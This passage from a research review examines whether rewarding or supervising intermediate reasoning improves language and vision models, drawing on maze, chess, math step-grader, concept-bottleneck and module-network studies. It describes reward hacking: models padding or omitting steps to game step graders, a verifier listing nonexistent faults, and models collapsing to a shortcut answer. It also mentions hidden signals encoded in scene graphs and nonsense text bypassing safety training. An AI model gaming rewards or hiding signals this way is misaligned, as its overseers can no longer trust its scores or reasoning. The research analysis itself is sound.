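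They also cite their own research on question answering, where fine-tuning pretrained models on incorrect traces with right answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct traces. In a study with human readers, the long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were best for training smaller models but hardest for people to interpret. In another study, showing people a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

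Their tentative explanation is that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. Some strings of text make a right answer more likely when they follow the question, and training teaches the model to produce such strings, whether or not they make sense to a reader. Apparent nonsense can also bypass a model's safety training, so text can influence a model even when people see no meaning in it.

Other researchers have found what look like backtracking, checking and even conversations between several points of view in the traces of reasoning models, and credit these patterns for the models' success. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that such analyses are often qualitative and don't establish that the patterns produce the answers. They accept that a trace can have an interpretable meaning, and claim only that it doesn't need one. They exclude messages to external tools from this claim, because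 the receiving program must be able to process them. The same exception would apply to a scene graph from which a program computes the answer.

The maze experiments support this limited claim well, because a single model that gains accuracy from irrelevant traces is enough to show that relevance isn't necessary. They provide less support for the advice in *Beyond Semantics* that enforcing meaning is unnecessary if the goal is better performance. The small models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no knowledge of language, so meaningful traces had no advantage for them over any other regular pattern. Meaningful traces may have an advantage for a pretrained model, and the results for Qwen suggest that they sometimes do, although the results on question answering point the other way.

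The swapped design is also an unusual test of whether a trace's meaning matters, because every trace was irrelevant yet still followed by the correct path, which made the traces easy to ignore. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own traces, and a reward for valid ones would change which responses it learns from. No model in these experiments received such a reward. The experiments show that a model can be accurate without valid traces, but not whether rewarding valid traces would make it more accurate or more reliable on unfamiliar mazes.

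### When the reward does check the trace

*AlphaMaze* (2025) rewards each valid move through a maze, but these moves make up the answer, so the reward doesn't check a search trace. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025), models write something closer to a search trace, giving the state before and after every action in a plan. A program called VAL verifies each change, and further fine-tuning penalizes logical errors. In the best result, 94 percent of plans were correct, 66 points above the baseline. The training is supervised and uses feedback rather than a reward, and the improvement includes the effect of practice on planning problems.

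Chess provides a better comparison. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis lists candidate moves, gives a likely continuation and a chance of winning for each, then chooses one. They then trained the models with GRPO, using either a reward for the chosen move alone or an additional reward for claims in the analysis that a program could check, mostly against a chess engine.

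| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rate | Choice matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then move reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then move and analysis rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Then move reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Then move and analysis rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

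With only the move reward, the analyses deteriorated as the moves improved, much like the traces of the random-wall model. One model chose a move that contradicted its own win rates more than two thirds of the time. Rewarding the analysis fixed this, but it raised the share of best moves found by only 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points in the two models. Estimated playing strength rose a little more, from 1670 to 1706 for one model and from 1670 to 1744 for the other, on a scale where 100 points is a modest advantage. The better analyses are useful to readers, but they don't prove that the model chose its move by comparing win rates, because it could choose a move first and then give it the highest win rate.

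The effect on answers is similarly small in logic problems. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for a statement, against it, and for the view that the evidence is insufficient. Rewarding each argument separately, with a proof checker for the first two, raised accuracy from 92.70 percent with an outcome reward to 93.67 percent, a gain of roughly 16 questions out of 1,700. Swapping the rewards for the arguments for and against lowered accuracy to 72.75 percent. This was far more harm than mismatched traces had done in the small maze models, where they did little or none. The difference is not very surprising, since a model can learn to ignore an irrelevant trace, but a misdirected reward pushes it toward bad arguments.

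Good traces may help more when they teach a method the model doesn't have. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied eight logic and algorithm puzzles on which a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning had almost no influence on its answers. With outcome rewards alone, accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent. When they first fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked traces, without the answers, it finished at roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of traces. In a separate experiment without worked traces, they added a reward for reasoning that influenced the answer or let another model work it out. The reasoning improved by those measures, but accuracy stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues suggest that such rewards change how a model uses and presents its reasoning but supply no new information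 about the task. The worked traces could supply that information. However, the study didn't test swapping traces between puzzles, and in the small maze models swapped traces helped as much as correct ones.

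## Grading the steps of mathematical and logical solutions

In the chess experiments, rewarding the analysis improved the analysis much more than it improved the moves. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found a similar difference in school mathematics. The study compared feedback on the steps of a solution with feedback on its final answer, and measured errors in both the steps and the answer.

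### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The study used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers wrongly. Reasoning error is the share of its correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. For example, in one problem a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by saying there are two days in a day.

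One version of the model learned through a simple form of reinforcement learning. It repeatedly wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that ended in the right answer. Another version imitated solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a trained grader picked one. An answer grader learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. A step grader, usually called a process reward model, learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct, in this case from human labels on 1,560 solutions.

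| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on answers | Answer grader | 14.2% | 3.7% |
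| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with answer grader | Answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to similar final-answer error, but the model that learned from answers made many more reasoning errors. The reasoning figures are rough because raters checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 12.4 percent in the third row would be 2.1 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8 percent if one was enough.

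This contrast is between imitation and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test a reward for steps. The last three rows do, since all three models began by imitating people. Their reasoning error rates are practically the same. Rewarding steps lowered final-answer error by 1.3 points compared with rewarding answers directly, but an answer grader, which needs no step labels, did just as well. When the models wrote only one solution per problem, final-answer error was 35.0 percent after training on answers, 34.4 percent with the step grader and 31.2 percent with the answer grader.

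The answer grader seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. It was trained on whether the final answer was right, but its predictions agreed with those labels only 77 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human judgments of the steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

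They also tested the models on unfamiliar problems, using pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. All the models got between 60 and 70 percent wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of feedback. Fewer reasoning errors on familiar problems didn't lead to more right answers on harder ones.

### A better grader for a fixed solver

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used far more human feedback. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and a version of GPT-4 learned to predict their labels. The grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, so one likely mistake gives the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, while nine at 0.99 and one at 0.30 score 0.27.

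The grader then chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. It picked one with the right answer on 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems, clearly beating both an answer grader and a majority vote. But the step grader and the answer grader were trained on different solutions, and most of the step-labeled ones were wrong solutions that an earlier grader had scored highly. A smaller experiment removed this difference by using the large step grader in place of human labelers. Three series of small graders were trained on the same solutions. The first got a label for every step, the second got the large grader's label for the whole solution, and the third got only a label for whether the final answer was right.

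Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Verdicts on whole solutions came next, probably because the large grader can reject a right answer that follows from wrong reasoning, which an answer check can't do. The further gain from step labels most likely arises because they also show where the mistake is.

The large graders were also tested under distribution shift, on recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics that could not have been in the models' training data. The step grader's choices were right on 72.9 percent of the 234 questions, compared with 63.8 percent for the answer grader and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

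These results don't show that step rewards make a model reason better, because the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout. The researchers deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. They scored each choice by its final answer, so they didn't measure how often the chosen solutions contained wrong steps. The researchers attribute the smaller effect that Uesato and colleagues found to the smaller number of step labels in that study.

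Choosing among solutions is also easier on a grader than training a solver, because a fixed solver can't learn to exploit the grader's flaws.

### How step graders learn, and how models exploit them

Human labels are expensive, so developers have looked for cheaper ones. *PRO-Step* (2026) lists several methods, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that sample continuations from a step and label it by how often the model reaches the right answer. Suppose the model generates 16 continuations from each step. A correct first step in a hard problem might lead to only 4 right answers, while a wrong step in an easy problem might lead to 12 because the model later corrects the mistake. The wrong step then gets the better label. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing would also produce about 4 right answers.

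Another model can instead judge each step, which is faster but passes on that model's mistakes. A third option is to check steps by rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned grader, which predicts whether a step is right and can be gamed, from a program that checks it. But a program needs something definite to check, which much written reasoning lacks.

*VeriGate* warns that models can exploit consistent flaws in learned step graders, as they do with other judges. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

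Even an accurate grader can create bad incentives if it combines step scores badly. If it multiplies them, twenty steps at 0.98 score 0.67 and ten score 0.82, so a model can raise its reward by merging or omitting steps. If it averages them, a model can raise its reward by padding instead. The solution above with one bad step averages 0.92, and adding ten correct but useless restatements of the problem at 0.99 would raise that to 0.96. The medical model whose average step score rose almost to the maximum while its accuracy fell may have raised its score in a similar way.

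### DeepSeek's two approaches

DeepSeek tried step graders while developing its reasoning model R1 but decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process.

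The developers instead trained a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and rewards for right answers and the required format, both checked by rules. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This shows that step rewards weren't necessary for a large improvement, but the paper gives no results for the versions with a step grader, so we can't tell whether step rewards would have made things worse. The developers still found step graders useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and they caution that their failed attempts don't prove the method can't work.

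Checking final answers doesn't help when the task is to prove something, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade whole proofs. It reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

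Under that reward, the verifier could earn full marks by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and included its assessment in the first verifier's reward. The average quality of the fault lists, as measured by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores remained as accurate as before. Because the first verifier was trained on the second's assessments, some of this improvement may come from learning what the second verifier accepts.

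The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Apart from a format check, its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of own score × quality of own fault list

A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies the flaws and scores the proof 0, but nothing if the model scores it 1. A correct proof that the model marks as correct earns 1. The model therefore gains by reporting its mistakes, and gains more by fixing them before it finishes.

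This design answers the earlier objections but has some drawbacks. It scores whole proofs, which avoids having to define a step. As the proof writer improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the new proofs. They labeled these proofs by running the verifier many times and keeping only the faults that repeated checks confirmed. In the last two rounds, this process entirely replaced human labeling.

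Given a large amount of computing power to write, check and revise proofs, the finished model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results measure the quality of the reasoning on new problems. They don't show what an intermediate reward adds to an outcome reward, because the proof is the final product, much as the graph is in R1-SGG. This also means that the question of whether the answer depends on the reasoning doesn't arise.

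### Checking numbers by rule

When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can often check the steps too. Mathematics suits this better than most subjects because the result of a calculation is the same number however the model words the sentence around it. A wrong result usually feeds into later steps and tends to spoil the answer, so rewarding right answers already discourages many wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on steps and on answers to agree less outside mathematics. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

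Scene graphs lack both advantages, because many of them fit the same picture and a mostly wrong one can still support the right answer. *PRO-Step* describes a similar difficulty with answering questions from retrieved documents, where each step must be logically valid and supported by the passages. Even in mathematics, a step contains more than numbers. A program that compared only numbers would give the face-mask solution full marks, because both of its calculations are right.

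Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a step reward, an outcome reward, or a mixture of the two. The step reward was based on the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test problems. The last two columns cover only 45 of them, on which the researchers also assessed whether the reasoning was free of contradictions and unsupported jumps.

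| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Steps matching reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

Rewarding only steps produced accuracy almost 10 points higher than rewarding only outcomes. A small model often gets every response to a problem wrong, but GRPO can still use step scores to favor the response that came closest. The step reward also includes some credit for the outcome, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the final answer.

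The reasoning itself looks worse with step rewards in the paper's table, which contradicts the abstract's claim that these rewards made reasoning more valid and kept its length closer to the reference. The model trained only with step rewards reasoned validly on about 10 of the 45 problems, compared with 18 for outcome rewards. Its solutions also differed most from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average, and sometimes repeated steps. Strangely, a smaller share of its steps matched the reference than before training, even though the reward measured this share.

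The mixture with 90 percent of the weight on steps did well on both answers and reasoning, which suggests that a small outcome reward may keep the steps in order. But 45 problems is a small sample, and each figure comes from a single run. Adding a step reward with 10 percent of the weight lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which may reflect variation between runs. All the test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the study doesn't measure performance under distribution shift.

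### Matching steps in order

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, designed a reward that makes repetition unprofitable. It applies to visual questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and compares the result of each written step with the results in one reference solution. Matches have to follow the reference order, and each reference result can match only once. The reward is

total = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × step share × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

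"Correct" and "consistent" are each 1 or 0. "Consistent" is 1 when the last step's result equals the stated answer. The step share is the number of matched steps divided by the number of steps the model wrote. The step term counts only when "correct" is 1.

Suppose a picture shows three boxes of 4 pencils and five boxes of 6, and the task is to find the total number of pencils. The reference results are 12, 30 and 42.

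| Results written | Steps matched | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 42 | 3 of 3 | 1.21 |
| 12, 12, 30, 42 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 32, 10, 42 | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| 42 | 1 of 1 | 1.21 |
| 12, 30, 41 | 2 of 3 | 0.10 |

Repeating a step lowers the reward, as intended. But the third response also loses credit, even though it is correct. It counts 4 pencils in each of the eight boxes and then adds the 2 extra in each of the larger ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternatives can lose credit in this way. The fourth response is an example of a problem they don't discuss. The formula divides by the number of steps written, not the number in the reference, so a model that writes only the final result gets full marks and has no incentive to show its working.

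After training, Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points in average accuracy on four benchmarks. The training also included imitating 5,000 worked solutions, judging solutions and finding a planted error. The ablations, on the 4-billion-parameter model, removed only the judging and planted-error exercises. That model averaged 60.3 percent untrained and 64.4 percent with the full method. It averaged 63.0 percent without the planted errors and 63.5 percent without the judging exercises.

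Every trained version received the step reward, so there is no outcome-only baseline to show what that reward contributed. The benchmarks differ from the training questions, so the gains are some evidence that the method as a whole transfers. But the study measured only answers, not whether the written steps improved, and no test targeted a particular shortcut.

### A larger model grading the steps

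Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to divide its reasoning into steps, each with a title, a thought and a reflection that connects it to the image. A 38-billion-parameter model graded the steps. Half of its training labels came from sampling 16 continuations of each step, and half came from GPT-4o. On new questions, its grades matched labels produced the same way 87.3 percent of the time.

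They then trained the same starting model with GRPO, using either an outcome reward or the grader's scores for both the steps and the answer. Both versions wrote in the same format, which avoids the problem with SpatialThinker's baseline.

| Training | MathVista | MMStar | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 54.3 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
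| GRPO, step and answer scores | 56.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 | 63.0 |

The outcome reward accounts for 3.4 points of the average gain and the grader for another 1.8. Chen and colleagues found gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points with a different training method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The advantage is therefore small but consistent, and it is largest on M3CoT, which also supplied some of the training questions.

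This study too measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the steps became more accurate. The grader is almost five times as large as the model it trained, so it may have passed on knowledge that an outcome reward can't supply. Training with GRPO lasted only 100 updates, which may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

When Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of responses, selecting by outcome made the reasoning longer in every round. Selecting by the grader's scores shortened it at first and then let it grow slowly. Accuracy ended up higher with the grader's scores, so longer reasoning was not better on these questions.

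### Deductions where no step reward worked

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) had much less success with problems that seem ideal for step rewards in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. In their linear algebra task, each sentence relates the prices of two dishes, and the model has to follow a chain of 5 to 14 such relations to find one price. Half the problems are missing a link, so the right answer is "Unknown". A program can check every intermediate price. In a second task, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

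Researchers tried many step rewards on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored it by measuring how uncertain the model was about its next words, matching intermediate values, or using a model as a judge. They rewarded the reasoning and answer separately or combined the two scores. None of these rewards helped on either task, and a reward that seemed plausible for one task didn't suit the other.

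An outcome reward alone also failed on the linear algebra task. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct traces | 53.7 | 17.8 | 66.5 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GRPO, easier problems first | 94.1 | 50.0 | 97.1 |
| GRPO with a correct trace in each group | 65.7 | 60.6 | 99.3 |

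After plain GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" to every problem. This shortcut is correct half the time, and GRPO cannot train the models out of it once every response to a problem earns the same reward.

If all five of the model's own responses are wrong, they tie with a score of 0. Adding a correct worked trace, which scores 1, breaks the tie. The trace's advantage is then about +2.2 and each wrong response's is about −0.4, so the model learns from the trace and moves away from its own mistakes. This method also beat plain GRPO on the logic task for all three models, by 8 to 28 points.

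A step reward should in principle break the same tie, by favouring a wrong answer with several correct prices over a bare "Unknown". Liu and colleagues give no figures for their attempts, so the reason for the failure is unclear, but the models may rarely have written enough correct steps for a reward to reinforce. Before training, they solved almost none of the answerable problems with chains of more than six relations. The success of worked traces and easier problems fits this explanation, as does Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that worked traces raised accuracy on puzzles while rewards for more useful reasoning did not.

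The study measured only final answers, on test problems built the same way as the training problems, so it does not show whether any of the step rewards improved the reasoning without improving the answers, as happened in chess. Counting the correct intermediate prices before and after training would have shown this, and also whether the models wrote enough of them for a step reward to have an effect.

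## Changing the intermediate structure to see whether the answer follows

After the chess models were trained with a reward for analysis, their moves almost always agreed with what they had written, but the models may have chosen the moves first. An experimenter can test this by changing what a model has written and seeing whether its answer changes too.

### Editing one line

For the cup question, this means changing "left of" to "right of" in the scene graph and letting the model finish. *Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out the general procedure for agents that reason in steps. The experimenter replaces one step with a contradictory one, discards the later steps, and has the model rewrite them and the answer. If the old ones stayed in place, the model could copy its answer from them and the edit would appear to have no effect.

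Measuring accuracy can't replace this test. In the toy example, the image policy and the mixed policy write equally good graphs and are almost equally accurate, but after the edit, the image policy answers "no" and the mixed policy still answers "yes". A shifted test also distinguishes them, but only if the experimenter has guessed which cue the mixed policy relies on, which isn't necessary when editing the graph. The maze experiments swapped traces during training, so they addressed a different question, whether a model needs relevant traces to learn from.

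An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model ignores its graph, because it may have worked out the relation from the boxes, which still place the cup on the left. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single reasoning step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from other steps. For the cup question, the experimenter should therefore swap the boxes as well as the relation. If the model can still see the picture, it may also answer from the picture instead of the edited graph. The experimenter can prevent this by hiding the picture, as Visionary-R1 does for its caption reward.

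A changed answer can also mislead, so the test needs an irrelevant edit as a control. Even with that control, if the edited words stated the answer, the test shows only that the model can copy.

Correcting mistakes instead of introducing them avoids some of these problems. If the model wrote a false relation and answered wrongly, the experimenter can replace it with the true one. This edit matches the picture, so the picture gives the model no basis for overriding it.

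### Correcting concepts in a bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made such corrections in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor scores the image on each of a fixed list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings". The classifier then predicts the label from those scores alone, without access to the image.

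One task was to grade knee arthritis in x-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the classifier learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an already trained concept predictor. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a weight sets how much concept errors count. The standard model has the same layers but no training on concepts, so it is an outcome-only baseline.

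| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong species, backgrounds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Concepts predicted on the side | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck did not worsen results on x-rays but worsened them by 2 to 7 points on birds. Corrections helped on both tasks. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results are optimistic because all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, so the true concepts nearly identified the species.

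Correcting the concepts in one x-ray model slightly increased its error. This was a joint model in which errors in the concepts counted for only a hundredth of their usual weight. Its classifier had learned to use whatever the concept predictor produced, which no longer matched the named concepts well. Koh and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy on labels and concepts isn't enough to predict how well corrections will work.

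For the last column, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with one type of place for each species, so that a model could learn to identify the species from the background. In the test pictures, they changed which place went with which species. The bottleneck models' error rates were about 14 points lower than the standard model's. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the background doesn't predict it well.

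This is good evidence that training on intermediate structure can make a model less likely to rely on a shortcut, although these models learned from concept labels rather than rewards and still got almost half of the birds wrong. It isn't clear that the bottleneck was responsible. The model in the bottom row, which learned to predict the concepts but didn't have to use them for the label, had the lowest error on ordinary bird photographs, so learning the concepts helped even without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues didn't report how accurate this model was on shuffled backgrounds, which would have shown whether robustness requires a bottleneck or only training on concepts.

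### When the scores carry more than the concepts

A bottleneck guarantees that the label depends on the concept scores, but the scores may contain more than the concepts. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model has to tell robins from wrens, in equal numbers, using only the concept "has wings". Every bird has wings, so a classifier that receives the true value can only guess. But if the concept predictor gives robins a score of 0.99 and wrens a score of 0.97, the classifier can learn to identify every bird correctly by answering "robin" above 0.98 and "wren" below it. Both scores round to 1, so the concept predictions also count as correct. If a user then changes the scores to their true value of 1, the classifier labels every bird a robin and its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

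*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the label that the scores add to the rounded concepts:

leakage = H(label | rounded concepts) − H(label | scores and rounded concepts)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Here, H is 1 when only the rounded concept is available and 0 when the score is also available, so the leakage is 1 bit.

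Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in x-ray models with one concept each. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while a classifier given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. A predicted concept can be more useful than the true one only if it carries other information.

Joint training encourages leakage, because the concept predictor learns partly from errors in predicting the label. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage even when the concept predictor finished training before the classifier began. The classifier had to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained neither digit. Both concepts were always false, so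 accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent. The classifier could use the concept scores because the score for "is a 4" reflects how far an image is from counting as a 4, which varies with the digit's shape.

### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round the scores before the classifier receives them. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on tasks with uninformative concepts back to about 50 percent. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded concepts can still carry a surprising amount of information, even if they are random and meaningless. They also found that neither adding an unlabeled concept to absorb the extra information nor removing correlations between concepts prevented leakage.

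*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, 2025) instead encourages the parts of the network that support each concept to form a coherent group, separate from the others. Models with more coherent groups were less sensitive to the background and responded better to corrections.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a classifier limited to an incomplete list can't be accurate. It proposes an extra training term that penalizes wrong labels when every concept has its true value. The classifier can then use other information but also has to respond to the concepts.

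Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck model with independent training identified 47.6 percent of species. A model with 500 extra unlabeled values and the new training term identified 73.3 percent, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved further when the concepts were corrected. On average, 4.3 of this model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the independent model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the new term. This shows that a model can respond properly to concepts without relying on them alone. The extra information may still be harmful, since the 500 values could include the background. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the concern about shortcuts but doesn't address it.

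A model can also have a low leakage score without depending on its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced scores for the extra information that predicted concepts carry about the label and about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied them to four types of model. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11 for leakage about the label, and the fourth scored only 0.002. The fourth type predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so leakage could not help it predict the label.

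Scene graphs consist of words and whole numbers, so they are more like rounded concepts than scores. But a model still chooses which objects to list, in what order, and exactly where to put each box. It could encode "yes" by listing the cup before the plate and "no" by listing the plate first, even in a graph that a grader would mark as perfect. A program that computed the answer from the boxes would ignore such signals, but a language model that reads its own graph might use them. Shuffling the order of the objects would therefore be a useful control edit.

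### Supervising the parts of a modular network

Neural module networks also compute the answer from intermediate results, but through a series of operations, each performed by a small trainable network called a module. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network finds the dogs, selects the black ones, and compares the number of black dogs with the total. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that each module did what its name suggested.

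*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module selected the objects it should. The task was to decide whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. Annotators marked the objects each module should select in 536 examples, and faithfulness was measured as the F1 between the module's selection and theirs. The available boxes limited this score to at most 0.89.

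| Network | Right answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted, with supervised modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Also with limited access to the sentence | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Among the networks trained on answers alone, the most accurate was also the least faithful. Its counting module had access to the image features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. The restricted counting module received only the selected boxes and their probabilities. Training the finding and filtering modules on objects from Visual Genome improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy. Limiting each module to the words it needed prevented the module that finds cars in "red car" from also taking the color into account.

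Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions about written passages. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved faithfulness, as the researchers measured it, and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

They then tested whether more faithful networks generalize better. On photographs they did not, and the least faithful network tended to do best in three tests with longer or unfamiliar combinations of operations. On text, networks trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" were tested on questions about minimums and "less than", and supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. The photograph and text results may differ because of what the supervision taught. A network that reliably finds every number in a passage has most of what it needs to find the minimum, while the supervised image modules were still far from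 reliable.

### Testing language models and agents

Nothing in a language model's design forces its answer to depend on the reasoning it writes, so only a test can show whether it uses that reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that the model barely used its written reasoning on the puzzles they studied.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that reasoning had a very large influence on the decisions of a driving model trained on examples with written reasoning. Whatever the camera showed, they replaced the model's reasoning with the same passage about an exit sign, which ended in "turn right". The model's F1 for choosing a direction fell from 72.1 to 11.8 percent.

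This could simply mean that the model copies the last direction it reads. To rule that out, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own reasoning and swapped only "left" and "right" in its conclusions. F1 still fell to 16.8 percent, and they conclude that the model follows the reasoning rather than matching words. But the swap also reversed the decision itself. In their example, the edited text still mentions a left-turn sign and then concludes that the vehicle should turn right. A model that reasoned from the sign would still turn left, so the low score suggests that the model copied the stated decision. A better test would change the sign's direction, delete the conclusion and let the model write a new one.

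The same model depended much less on its reasoning when it had to plot a path to a target. With the fixed passage, the average distance from the correct path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A test on one type of question therefore can't establish whether a model uses its reasoning in general.

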